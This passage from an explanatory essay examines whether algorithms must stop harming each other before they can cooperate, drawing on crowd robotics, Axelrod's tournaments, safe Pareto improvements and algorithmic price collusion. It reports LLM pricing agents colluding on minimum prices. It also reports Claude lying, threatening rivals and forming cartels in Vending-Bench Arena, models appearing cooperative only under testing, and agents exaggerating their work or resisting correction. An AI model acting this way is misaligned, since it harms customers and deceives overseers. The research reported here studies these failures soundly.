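| Drives straight ahead and slows or stops for people | None | Stalled above 0.55 people per square metre |

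Comparing the first and third methods is informative because both used the same model of where people were heading. They differed mainly in whether the program's predictions included people and the robot making room for each other. The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved, but this was true for every method.

The last row counts against the strong version of the rival view. That robot reliably avoided people without any model of cooperation, by slowing down or stopping. But it had trouble reaching the other side, and in a dense crowd it needed cooperation to get there safely. Most useful algorithms are in the same position. A trading program could avoid collisions by never trading, and a delivery robot by never leaving its depot, but neither would do its job.

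Stopping may make things worse for a robot. According to Caltech, where Trautman did this work, he found that passers-by generally ignore a robot that moves with purpose. Once it pauses, they may gather round and keep it from moving again.

Later researchers took up both approaches. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the conclusion that a model of joint collision avoidance is a "prerequisite" for effective navigation in a dense crowd. This is nearly the reverse of Chiodo and Müller's claim, because a model of cooperation has to come first. *Frozone* (2020) instead has the robot identify areas where it is likely to freeze and steer around them. This one-sided avoidance should work well when there is enough space to go around.

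When all the moving parties are robots, designers can build the mutual adjustment into a rule. *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg et al., 2011) gives one such rule. Two robots on course to collide each calculate the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision for a set period, and each makes at least half of that change. If they need to separate sideways by an extra 20 centimetres per second, each contributes at least 10. They don't need to exchange messages, but half is enough only because the other robot follows the same rule. If the other keeps straight on, the first may have made only half the necessary change. It may still avoid the collision when it recalculates, but the rule no longer guarantees that it will.

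Trautman and colleagues tried an earlier version of this method in the cafeteria and judged it unsuitable, partly because people do not choose their speed and direction by the robot's formula. Errors in tracking people, a problem unrelated to cooperation, also made the robot behave erratically, and it sometimes failed to react to a single person walking straight at it.

Reciprocal avoidance is the rival view's best example. The robots share the effort, both benefit, and neither can be sure of avoiding a collision unless the other does its part. But their designers gave them matching rules, much as Shoham and Tennenholtz's programmers agreed on traffic laws for their robots, and the robots learned none of this from each other.

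### Whether cooperation can be added afterwards

If avoiding a collision is already cooperation, then building algorithms to work alone and teaching them to cooperate later could be a mistake. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes this case about very capable AI systems. The paper uses "solipsistic" to mean developed as if the rest of the world did not respond to what the system does. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, adjust it against a fixed measure of what people like, and score it on tests that never change. After release, the model interacts with people, institutions and other algorithms that change in response to it.

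Their opening example resembles Hammond and colleagues' story of assistants that book too many tables, except that here other systems react. The restaurants' systems respond to phantom reservations by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match partly fictitious demand. Some people cannot get a table even though restaurants that appear full have empty ones.

Trivedi and colleagues express the underlying problem mathematically. When a system exploits a pattern more aggressively, its results change in two ways. The direct effect is what would happen if everyone else carried on as before, and the indirect effect comes from how others respond. Training on past data measures only the direct effect. Suppose an extra batch of phantom bookings would be worth 3 to a system's users if restaurants did not react, but the restaurants' reaction lowers that value by 5. The change looks like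 a gain of 3 in training but is a loss of 2 in use. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation "self-undermining".

They argue that even a highly capable system may be unable to predict the other parties' reactions and allow for them, because those parties are also predicting the system. It would have to model their model of its own model, and would have to cut off this regress somewhere. The two cars show why prediction alone can fail. If each chooses its side by predicting the other, neither has a firm basis for its prediction until something outside the game, such as a convention, determines which side each should take.

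Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones. They deny that it is just another skill developers can add to a finished system. Developers can train a model to be polite, helpful and deferential, but they train it on a fixed record of human judgements. After release, users change what they want, and other systems learn to exploit the model's predictable behaviour. A capable model may also learn to appear cooperative only while developers are testing it. A released system can also move everyone into a bad equilibrium that is hard to leave because people and other systems have adapted to it.

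This argument is weaker for collisions like the one between the two cars. The mathematical result assumes that other parties' responses make things worse for the system that provoked them, but in a coordination game the responses help. If a car always keeps right, other drivers have a reason to keep right when they meet it, and its rule works better. So the proof applies to conflicts of interest, such as the scramble for tables, and leaves open whether developers could add a simple convention later.

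Societies have sometimes changed conventions long after adopting them. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967. The government could organise the change for everyone at once, which no driver could have done alone. This supports Trivedi and colleagues' emphasis on institutions, but it also shows that an established equilibrium need not be permanent.

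Their definition also settles part of the dispute, because if cooperation includes any process by which a society avoids harmful equilibria, avoiding a collision is often cooperation. Chiodo and Müller's claim has the same weakness if it is read as true by definition. Neither definition shows which abilities developers should build first.

### Waiting at random

A defender of Chiodo and Müller can reply that some algorithms avoid each other without contact, by waiting for random periods. The classic case is ALOHA, a radio network that the University of Hawaii built around 1970. Its stations shared a channel, and if two transmitted at once, they garbled each other's messages. The later "slotted" version divides time into short slots, and a message gets through if exactly one station transmits in a slot.

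Suppose N stations always have something to send, and each transmits in any given slot with probability 1/N. A particular station succeeds if it transmits and the other N − 1 stay silent, which has probability (1/N)(1 − 1/N)^(N−1). Any of the N stations could be the successful one, so the probability that a slot carries a message is N times this, or (1 − 1/N)^(N−1). This is about 39% with 10 stations and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows.

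The method reduces collisions but does not eliminate them. With 10 stations, about 35% of slots are empty and 26% contain a collision. The stations need to know roughly how many others there are. If 20 stations each transmit with probability 1/10, as though there were only 10, about 61% of slots contain a collision and only 27% carry a message. Still, no station has to identify, contact or understand any other, so the method requires far less than people usually mean by cooperation.

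The reply is that a station gains by ignoring the rule. With 10 stations that all obey, each gets a message through in about 3.9% of slots. If one of them transmits in every slot, it succeeds whenever the other nine are silent, which is about 39% of the time. It does ten times better, and the others get nothing through. If a second station does the same, no messages get through. The channel works only because every station follows the random waiting rule when it could gain by breaking it, and that shared restraint looks like cooperation.

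In Stein's terms, following the waiting rule is even the more demanding kind of cooperation. A station that breaks the rule gains, at least until others do the same, whereas a driver who doesn't keep right endangers himself. So a method that seems to need no cooperation depends on something to make stations wait, such as a technical standard that manufacturers follow.

That dependence suggests that the cooperation may lie with the manufacturers rather than the machines. In *Oblivious Collaboration* (2011), one company makes all the devices and gives each a list of radio frequencies. A device moves to the next frequency on its list whenever it detects interference. With suitable lists, n devices can each end up on their own frequency if there are at least 2n − 1 frequencies. The devices need only sense interference, and the method involves no randomness. They behave as if they had agreed,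 but only because the company designed the lists to work together. Rival companies would have to reach a real agreement to get the same result.

Algorithms can even use collisions to cooperate. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) covers problems in which several players repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality, such as radio channels, and interfere with each other if they choose the same one. In Boursier and Perchet's 2019 method, the players have no other way to communicate, so they collide on purpose. At times fixed in advance, one player collides with another to send a 1 or avoids colliding to send a 0. The players use this code to share their estimates of how good each channel is. Once they have identified the best channels, they divide them up and stop colliding.

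Each of these collisions harms the players, so they are cooperating while still harming each other, and their cooperation allows the harm to end. This counts against the reading that cooperation cannot begin until harm has stopped. It is a limited counterexample, because the players accept the harm deliberately and their designer gave them a common code before they met. Two algorithms from unrelated teams would have no such code, so their collisions would do harm without conveying a message.

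## The case that cooperation can coexist with harm and rest on the threat of it

Players who collide on purpose to send each other messages fit a more general view that two parties can both harm each other and cooperate a lot, or do very little of either, because harm and cooperation are not opposite ends of one scale. Some cooperation may work only because each party could harm the other.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes how soldiers in opposing First World War trenches often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. They did so against orders, and could keep it up because the same small units faced each other for long periods. Each side could still resume killing at any time, and that threat gave the other a reason to hold back.

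### How a threat can support cooperation

In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting. Suppose instead that two programs play the same game repeatedly, without knowing which round will be the last. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the programs knew which round was the last, both would defect in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

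Let w be the weight of the next round's payoff relative to the current one's. It is less than 1 because later payoffs may matter less and the programs may never meet again. A payoff of 1 in every round is then worth 1 + w + w² + …, which equals 1/(1 − w).

Now suppose B uses permanent retaliation, which means that it cooperates until A defects and then defects forever. If A always cooperates, it gets 3/(1 − w). If A defects in the first round, it gets 5, and after that it can do no better than 1 per round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good for A if

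3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. If both programs use permanent retaliation and w is that high, neither gains by defecting, and they cooperate in every round.

They also never retaliate, so they look harmless to an observer, but their cooperation depends on what each would do if the other defected. If B's developer removed B's ability to defect, A could get 5 in every round and leave B with 0. Making only one party harmless therefore destroys the cooperation, whereas one party's safeguard can be enough to stop a feedback loop.

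Chiodo and Müller could answer that retaliation is deliberate and so is not a collision, and that their claim may concern only accidental harm. They could also answer that the programs would cooperate without any threat if developers could remove both programs' ability to defect. But the developers would need an agreement to do that, and something to enforce it.

A threat makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If one program always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too, so permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium no matter how much the programs value the future.

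### Axelrod's tournaments

To find out which rules do well in practice, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament. He received 14 entries and added a program that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself.

The winner was tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points per game, while constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600.

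The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that never defected first, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. This partly supports Chiodo and Müller, because avoiding unprovoked harm distinguished the successful programs from the rest more than any other trait did.

But niceness was not enough to win. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving program, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th out of 62 entries and tit for tat won again.

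The forgiving program did badly because some of the new entries were designed to find opponents they could exploit. One, called Tester, defects in the first round to test the other player's response. If the other player ever retaliates, Tester cooperates once as an apology and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise, it soon starts defecting every other round. Maynard Smith's program never retaliated because Tester never defects twice in a row. Tester therefore alternated between 5 and 3 points, averaging 4, while Maynard Smith's program alternated between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. Tit for tat retaliated at once, so Tester apologized and switched to playing tit for tat.

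Exploitation did not succeed in the long run either. Tester came only 46th, because it lost more points to retaliation by other programs than it gained from its victims. Axelrod also simulated a series of future tournaments in which successful programs became more common. An exploitative program called Harrington, which had come eighth, spread for about 200 generations. It then declined as its victims disappeared and was extinct by the thousandth generation.

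These results depend on which programs people entered. Axelrod proved that when the future matters enough, no rule is best against every opponent. But tit for tat also won five of six hypothetical tournaments in which he changed the mix of opponents, and came second in the other.

### What happens after a mistake

Retaliation lowers scores when programs make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat programs are cooperating and A defects by accident in round 10. In round 11, B retaliates, while A cooperates because B cooperated in round 10. In round 12, A retaliates for round 11 and B cooperates. The pattern repeats, so each program alternates between 5 and 0 points and averages 2.5 per round, instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

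A second mistake may end the alternating retaliation, but it is just as likely to make both programs defect in every round. If each program makes rare mistakes at random, the pair eventually spends about a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. The long-run average payoff is then (3 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

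Something similar happened in the first tournament. A program called Joss played tit for tat but defected 10% of the time when the other player had just cooperated. Against tit for tat, its first such defection came in round 6 and started a feud. Another in round 25 started a second feud on top of the first, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236.

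A feud that starts with a mistake is a collision, because it is an unintended feedback loop that hurts both programs. The rule that protects cooperation from exploiters therefore also produces collisions. But even while the two tit-for-tat programs alternate between cooperating and defecting, they average 2.5 points a round, far more than the 1 they would get from constant defection. They regularly harm each other and still gain from the relationship, which counts against the reading that cooperation cannot begin until harm has stopped.

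A program can shorten these feuds by sometimes ignoring a defection. Suppose each program follows tit for tat but ignores a defection with probability 1/4. After a mistake, an average of three retaliations follow before one program ignores a defection and both return to cooperation. In each round in which only one program defects, the pair scores 5 + 0 points instead of 3 + 3, a loss of one point. The pair therefore loses about four points in total from each mistake, instead of the one point per round it would keep losing under ordinary tit for tat.

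Too much forgiveness would invite exploitation. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points immediately, but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round if the other player retaliates. If the other player forgives a defection with probability 1/4, the expected loss is 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, so defecting is not worthwhile if the players value the next round almost as much as the current one. If that probability is above 1/3, the expected loss falls below 2 and defecting becomes worthwhile. So the programs can greatly reduce accidental harm, but they cannot give up retaliation completely.

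### Cooperation and conflict in living groups

The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann (2009) rated groups of living things on two separate scales, cooperation and conflict. *Contextual organismality* builds on their view that an organism is a unit whose parts cooperate extensively and have little conflict. If cooperation always removed conflict, the requirement of little conflict would be unnecessary.

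Cooperation and harm coexist in a honeybee colony. The workers raise the queen's young together, but some also lay their own eggs, which other workers eat. This harms the workers that laid the eggs but helps keep the colony working together.

A group's position on the scales can also change. *Contextual organismality* describes single-celled microbes that normally compete but may cooperate closely when starving. They form a fruiting body, a structure from which only some of the cells survive and spread. This would not count as cooperation under a definition that requires every party to do better, because many of the cells die.

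Measuring cooperation and conflict on separate scales makes it easier to notice groups that have little of either, such as neighbours who never quarrel and never help each other. It does not settle which usually changes first, since groups might be able to have high levels of both even if most reduce conflict before they cooperate much.

### Harmless hunters who never cooperate

Game theorists use the stag hunt to describe parties who could gain by cooperating but may be too unsure of each other to try. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

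| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Let p be the probability that B hunts stag. A gets 4p on average from hunting stag and always gets 3 from hunting hare, so A should hunt stag only if p is at least 0.75. If each hunter thinks the other is 70% likely to hunt stag, both will hunt hare.

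In the strict sense, this outcome is still mutual harm, because both could have had 4. But neither hare hunter makes the other worse off, since each gets 3 whatever the other does. They have no collision left to prevent and both prefer the same outcome, but they don't trust each other enough to reach it.

The threat of retaliation can reduce how confident players need to be in each other before they cooperate. Suppose A and B are about to start a repeated prisoner's dilemma with w = 0.9, and each must choose between always defecting and permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. If B always defects, A gets a total of 9 by choosing retaliation and 10 by always defecting. If B chooses retaliation, A gets 30 by choosing it too and 14 by always defecting. A therefore risks losing 1 point to gain 16, and it should choose retaliation if it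 thinks the chance that B will do so is at least 1/17, or about 6%.

Even strong incentives may not produce cooperation if the parties lack the skills to work together. Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, simulated pairs of robots hunting in an arena. A hare was worth 50 to the robot that caught it. A stag was worth 500 to each robot if they caught it together and nothing to a robot that caught it alone. With these payoffs, a robot needs to be only 10% sure that its partner will help catch the stag for the stag to be worth as much on average as the hare.

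A small neural network controlled each robot. Networks whose robots collected more food left more copies in the next generation, with random changes. Bernard and colleagues first let the robots evolve in an arena with only hares, then added stags and continued for thousands of generations. They repeated the experiment 30 times and compared the results with a standard game-theoretic model, in which a single gene switches an individual from hunting hares to hunting stags.

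| Simulation | Result in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Single-gene model | Joint stag hunting took over in all 30 |
| Robots | Joint stag hunting evolved in 1, where it made up under 30% of catches |
| Robots, with a stag caught alone also worth 50 | Robots still hunted alone in 25 |
| Robots, each paired with a copy of itself | Joint stag hunting took over in 4 |

The third row removes the risk of trying for a stag alone and ending up with nothing. Most robots still failed to cooperate, so that risk was not the main obstacle. In the runs that did produce cooperation, the robots circled each other while moving towards the stag, which let each keep its partner in view. A robot gains little from evolving part of this behaviour, or from evolving all of it when its partner has not.

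This is evidence against the idea that harmless algorithms already have much of what they need to cooperate. The evidence is limited because the robots had learned to hunt alone, not to avoid each other. Bernard and colleagues suggest that cooperation may develop by reusing abilities that evolved for another purpose, and tracking another robot to avoid it could be one of those abilities. A designer could also program the circling directly instead of waiting for random changes to produce it.

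### Removing the harm before settling the dispute

Parties can sometimes make a dispute harmless before they agree on how to settle it, which is the order Chiodo and Müller recommend. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to an interaction that leaves every party at least as well off, however the original interaction would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with a story about two countries that both want a desert containing oil.

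Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or give way. By default, both countries raise armies, so if both representatives demand the desert, the countries go to war. The countries cannot predict what their representatives will do. If each expects the other side to give way, neither will agree to share the desert.

The countries may still be able to agree not to raise armies. A representative can then demand the desert only by sending the country's leader, and rival demands do not cause a war. But each country also tells its representative to act as if rival demands were as bad as war, for example by making the representative's pay depend on it.

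| | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies | Scores for the representatives in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| A demands, B gives way | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A gives way, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same scores with or without armies, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes.

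If each representative makes the demand a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of this game, war breaks out in 1/16 of cases and each country averages 0.75. Without armies, each averages 1. The countries do not need to know these probabilities to accept the change, because neither can lose from it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives. First, the representatives never choose a dominated option, and removing such options does not affect their other choices. Raising an army dominates not raising one in the original game, so this assumption lets the countries ignore the unarmed options when they predict what would happen by default. Second, the representatives play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. This could fail if the names matter, for instance by creating a focal point.

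The countries' instructions must also be public, binding and conditional on each other. A country that disarmed alone could be invaded, and would then score −5 while the invader scored 5. So the countries remove the harm before they settle who gets the desert, but removing it already requires an enforceable agreement. The threat also still affects the result, because a representative who gives way is avoiding a score of −3.

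One party can sometimes make a similar change alone by giving its AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the party really cares about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

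They tested this with 101 threats against agents based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. Telling a model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model first checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewites it as an ordinary threat. Finally, with no record of the first two steps, it decides whether to give in, so its decision can't depend on knowing that the threat is harmless. Training the model on suitable examples worked about as well, but it changed the model's behaviour in situations without threats more than the three-step method did.

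Later work extends the idea to more kinds of games. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each player −9 and every other outcome gives them 6 in total. The players first sell an outsider the right to any points they save by avoiding a crash. They then make their choices symbolically. If the result is a crash, they choose a safe outcome in the real game and pay the outsider the 24 points they save, so each still ends up with −9 and their incentives stay the same. If each player dares a sixth of the time, a symbolic crash has a 1/36 chance, so the right is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3, which the players divide between them.

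Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on random two-player games and found that letting the players pay each other greatly increased how often an improvement existed. But payments also tended to make it harder for them to agree on which improvement to use.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, sees this as one of the main obstacles, since two parties that insist on different improvements have to bargain again. Another obstacle is that a party may demand more once it knows that failing to agree will do it little harm. If the two countries paid their representatives to be bolder because war was no longer possible, neither could be sure of gaining from disarmament.

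DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé address both obstacles in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). They study programs that bargain as usual but switch to an outcome better for everyone if bargaining fails. Under certain assumptions, each party prefers to use such a program and ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely. However, each program must be able to check what the other would have done in different circumstances. That may be possible for two AI systems that show each other their code, but not for algorithms that cannot tell which others are present, the situation that most worries Chiodo and Müller.

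## The case that some algorithms should keep working against each other

Another objection to Chiodo and Müller is that, if what matters is harm to people, some algorithms should keep working against each other, because peace between them would harm people. Two countries that agree not to raise armies need not harm anyone else, but two shops that agree to end a price war make their customers pay more.

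### Who gains from a price war

Economists often study price competition with a model that goes back to Joseph Bertrand in 1883. Sellers of identical goods choose their prices at the same time, and the one with the lowest price gets all the customers. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 for a unit. Sixty buyers would each pay up to 20 for a unit, and another 40 would each pay up to 15.

If both sellers charge 20, they share the 60 keener buyers and earn 300 each. If one cuts its price to 19, it serves all 60 and earns 540. The other can then charge 18 and earn 480. Each has a reason to keep undercutting until the price is close to 10 and both earn almost nothing.

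| Price | Units sold | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 600 | 0 |
| 15 | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 800 |

The price war harms both sellers, who lose 600 between them. But the buyers gain 800, partly because 40 people who could not afford the good can now buy it. A safeguard that stopped the two programs from undercutting each other would protect the sellers, but the buyers would lose more than the sellers saved.

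Real competition is usually milder. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that sellers keep some profit if their products differ, though less than a monopolist would make.

Sellers who compete repeatedly may also avoid a price war without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can make undercutting unprofitable. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) therefore describes collusion as an antisocial form of cooperation and predicts that similar obstacles will hinder both.

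### Anthropic's pricing agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put language-model agents into a pricing game of this kind. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes markets of three to eight agents, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. Some groups had a private channel. In round 1, one agent pointed out that everyone's wholesale cost was 10, so a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

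Other groups had no direct way to communicate. They watched a public listings board and matched each other's prices to the penny.

The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion, but the price matching is harder to interpret. Sellers with equal costs also charge the same price when they compete fiercely, so matching suggests collusion only if the price was well above 10. Anthropic calls the result collusion but does not report the price. It thinks the agents' similarity was partly responsible, since agents that all act alike can stop competing with each other.

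The agents with a private channel learned not to work against each other, as Chiodo and Müller recommend. But they avoided a price war by cooperating to set minimum prices, and one of them offered to coordinate before a price war could have cost anyone much. This fits the view that avoiding harm is already cooperation better than the view that it has to come before cooperation.

### High prices without an agreement

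Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had already shown in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that much simpler programs could learn to keep prices high. They used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of scores that estimate how profitable each price will be in the long run, given what both sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices and two sellers, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After every round, the program updates the score for the price it has just charged:

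new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α controls how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to the future. The programs choose prices at random at first and experiment less over time.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the pricing programs captured. The programs averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on how they learned and experimented. They punished price cuts by lowering their own prices, then gradually returned to the old level. When the researchers reduced the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the figure fell to 16%, and programs with no memory of past prices also gained little. Both results suggest that the threat of retaliation kept prices high. Collusion weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four.

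The programs learned slowly, however. At typical settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. Their review also cites experiments in which collusion disappeared when programs experimented enough, or broke down when programs moved to a market they had not trained in.

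Researchers also dispute whether the high prices always depend on threats. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) offer another explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. A program that updates only the score for the price it has just charged can have badly outdated scores for other prices. While both sellers charge a high price, each learns that this pays well, but its low score for undercutting may date from when the other seller was also charging little. Programs that update every score at the same speed avoid this problem.

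*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that programs can reach high prices without any information about the game or even the existence of a rival. Two identical programs that use no randomness always do so in the long run, whereas programs that keep making random choices learn to compete. Many economists would not call the first result collusion, because neither program is rewarding or punishing the other, but customers still pay too much.

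Sellers could therefore choose programs that compete, including the domination-avoiding kind that provably cannot collude, but they may have little reason to. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) lets two owners choose how much their Q-learning programs experiment. In every equilibrium, both owners earn more than they would by competing. Each tends to choose more experimentation than would be best for the pair, because experimenting helps a program exploit its rival. The extra experimentation weakens the collusion but does not end it.

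### Language models that set prices

Pricing agents based on language models do not need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. The agents could see past prices and their own sales and leave themselves notes, but they could not communicate. They were instructed to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

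Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for pricing agents, with 21 runs of each, in a market where the unit cost was 1, the competitive price 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Agents told not to undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits. Agents reminded that they would usually sell more at a lower price charged less, but their average price of 1.69 was still above the competitive price.

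Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices by returning to earlier points in the runs and replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. The effects are small, but they show that writing about avoiding price wars helps cause high prices.

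In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The sellers still overcharged, with an average price of 1.79, but they captured about 43% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, less than the GPT-4 sellers had.

Most of these experiments pair a program with a copy of itself. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning at its lowest setting. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none of it even though they were not competing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove away too many customers.

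Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. But Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek because they charged slightly less and won more customers. So a regulator that blamed whoever raised prices first would miss the sellers that profited most.

### German petrol stations

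The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations that began adopting pricing software in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in four behaviours: how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, which happened at about 20% of stations.

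Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The effect was much stronger where stations had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, and Assad and colleagues found no increase if only some did. (The 28% that Hammond and colleagues cite for markets with two competitors comes from a 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors.)

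This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station understand its own customers. Adopters in fully automated markets also became quicker to follow a rival's price cuts, but not its price increases.

The reason the stations charged more is less clear. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. Rivals may have charged more because they shared a supplier, not because separate programs learned to collude. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they cannot observe which software each station used.

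### What the law covers in 2026

US competition law mostly targets agreements between rivals, not high prices themselves. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*, a federal appeals court held in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels did not break the law by separately licensing the same pricing software unless they had agreed among themselves to use it or follow its recommendations.

In July 2026, a different appeals court allowed a similar case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City to proceed. According to Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, the plaintiffs allege that the software used each hotel's confidential data to advise its competitors, and that the hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

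The Justice Department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, also centers on confidential data. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, the settlement bars RealPage from marketing algorithms that use competitors' sensitive data if the data is less than a year old or concerns active leases.

California has gone further than other states. Since January 2026, it has expressly prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to fix prices. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is "common" if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data. The law also forbids coercing another business into adopting such an algorithm's prices. But businesses that use their own software are unaffected, according to a legislative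 analysis that Bloomberg Law (2025) cites.

These rules don't clearly cover separate programs that learn to keep prices high by watching public prices. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that adopting such software independently would be legal in most jurisdictions. The minimum prices that Anthropic's agents negotiated look much more like an illegal agreement, but it is uncertain who would be liable if the owners had asked the agents only to make a profit. Where the agents had no private channel, a court would have no messages between them to consider as evidence.

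### Training against three failures at once

William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that efforts to prevent one of Hammond and colleagues' three failures (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) can encourage another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson considers three ways to train agents in groups.

Training agents purely to work as a team should reduce miscoordination, but agents that readily set aside their own task for the group's may also collude on a large scale. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution gives agents a reason to exaggerate what they did or hide their work so others can't take credit for it. Competitive training can make agents harder to exploit, but it may also encourage conflict and make them hold on to their goals when people try to correct them.

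Anderson's example of competitive behaviour comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run rival vending businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened competitors, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic blamed this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained a later model without either.

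The cartels complicate the idea of a simple trade-off. A competitive agent may collude whenever collusion is more profitable, so developers cannot prevent it just by making agents more competitive. Anderson's argument also rests on a few examples rather than an experiment comparing all three failures under each kind of training. Outside markets, agents that developers meant to work separately have also helped each other do harm.

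### Limiting the duty to avoid collisions

A defender of Chiodo and Müller can reply that the duty of algorithms to avoid collisions could cover only those that also harm users or the public, which would leave shops free to compete.

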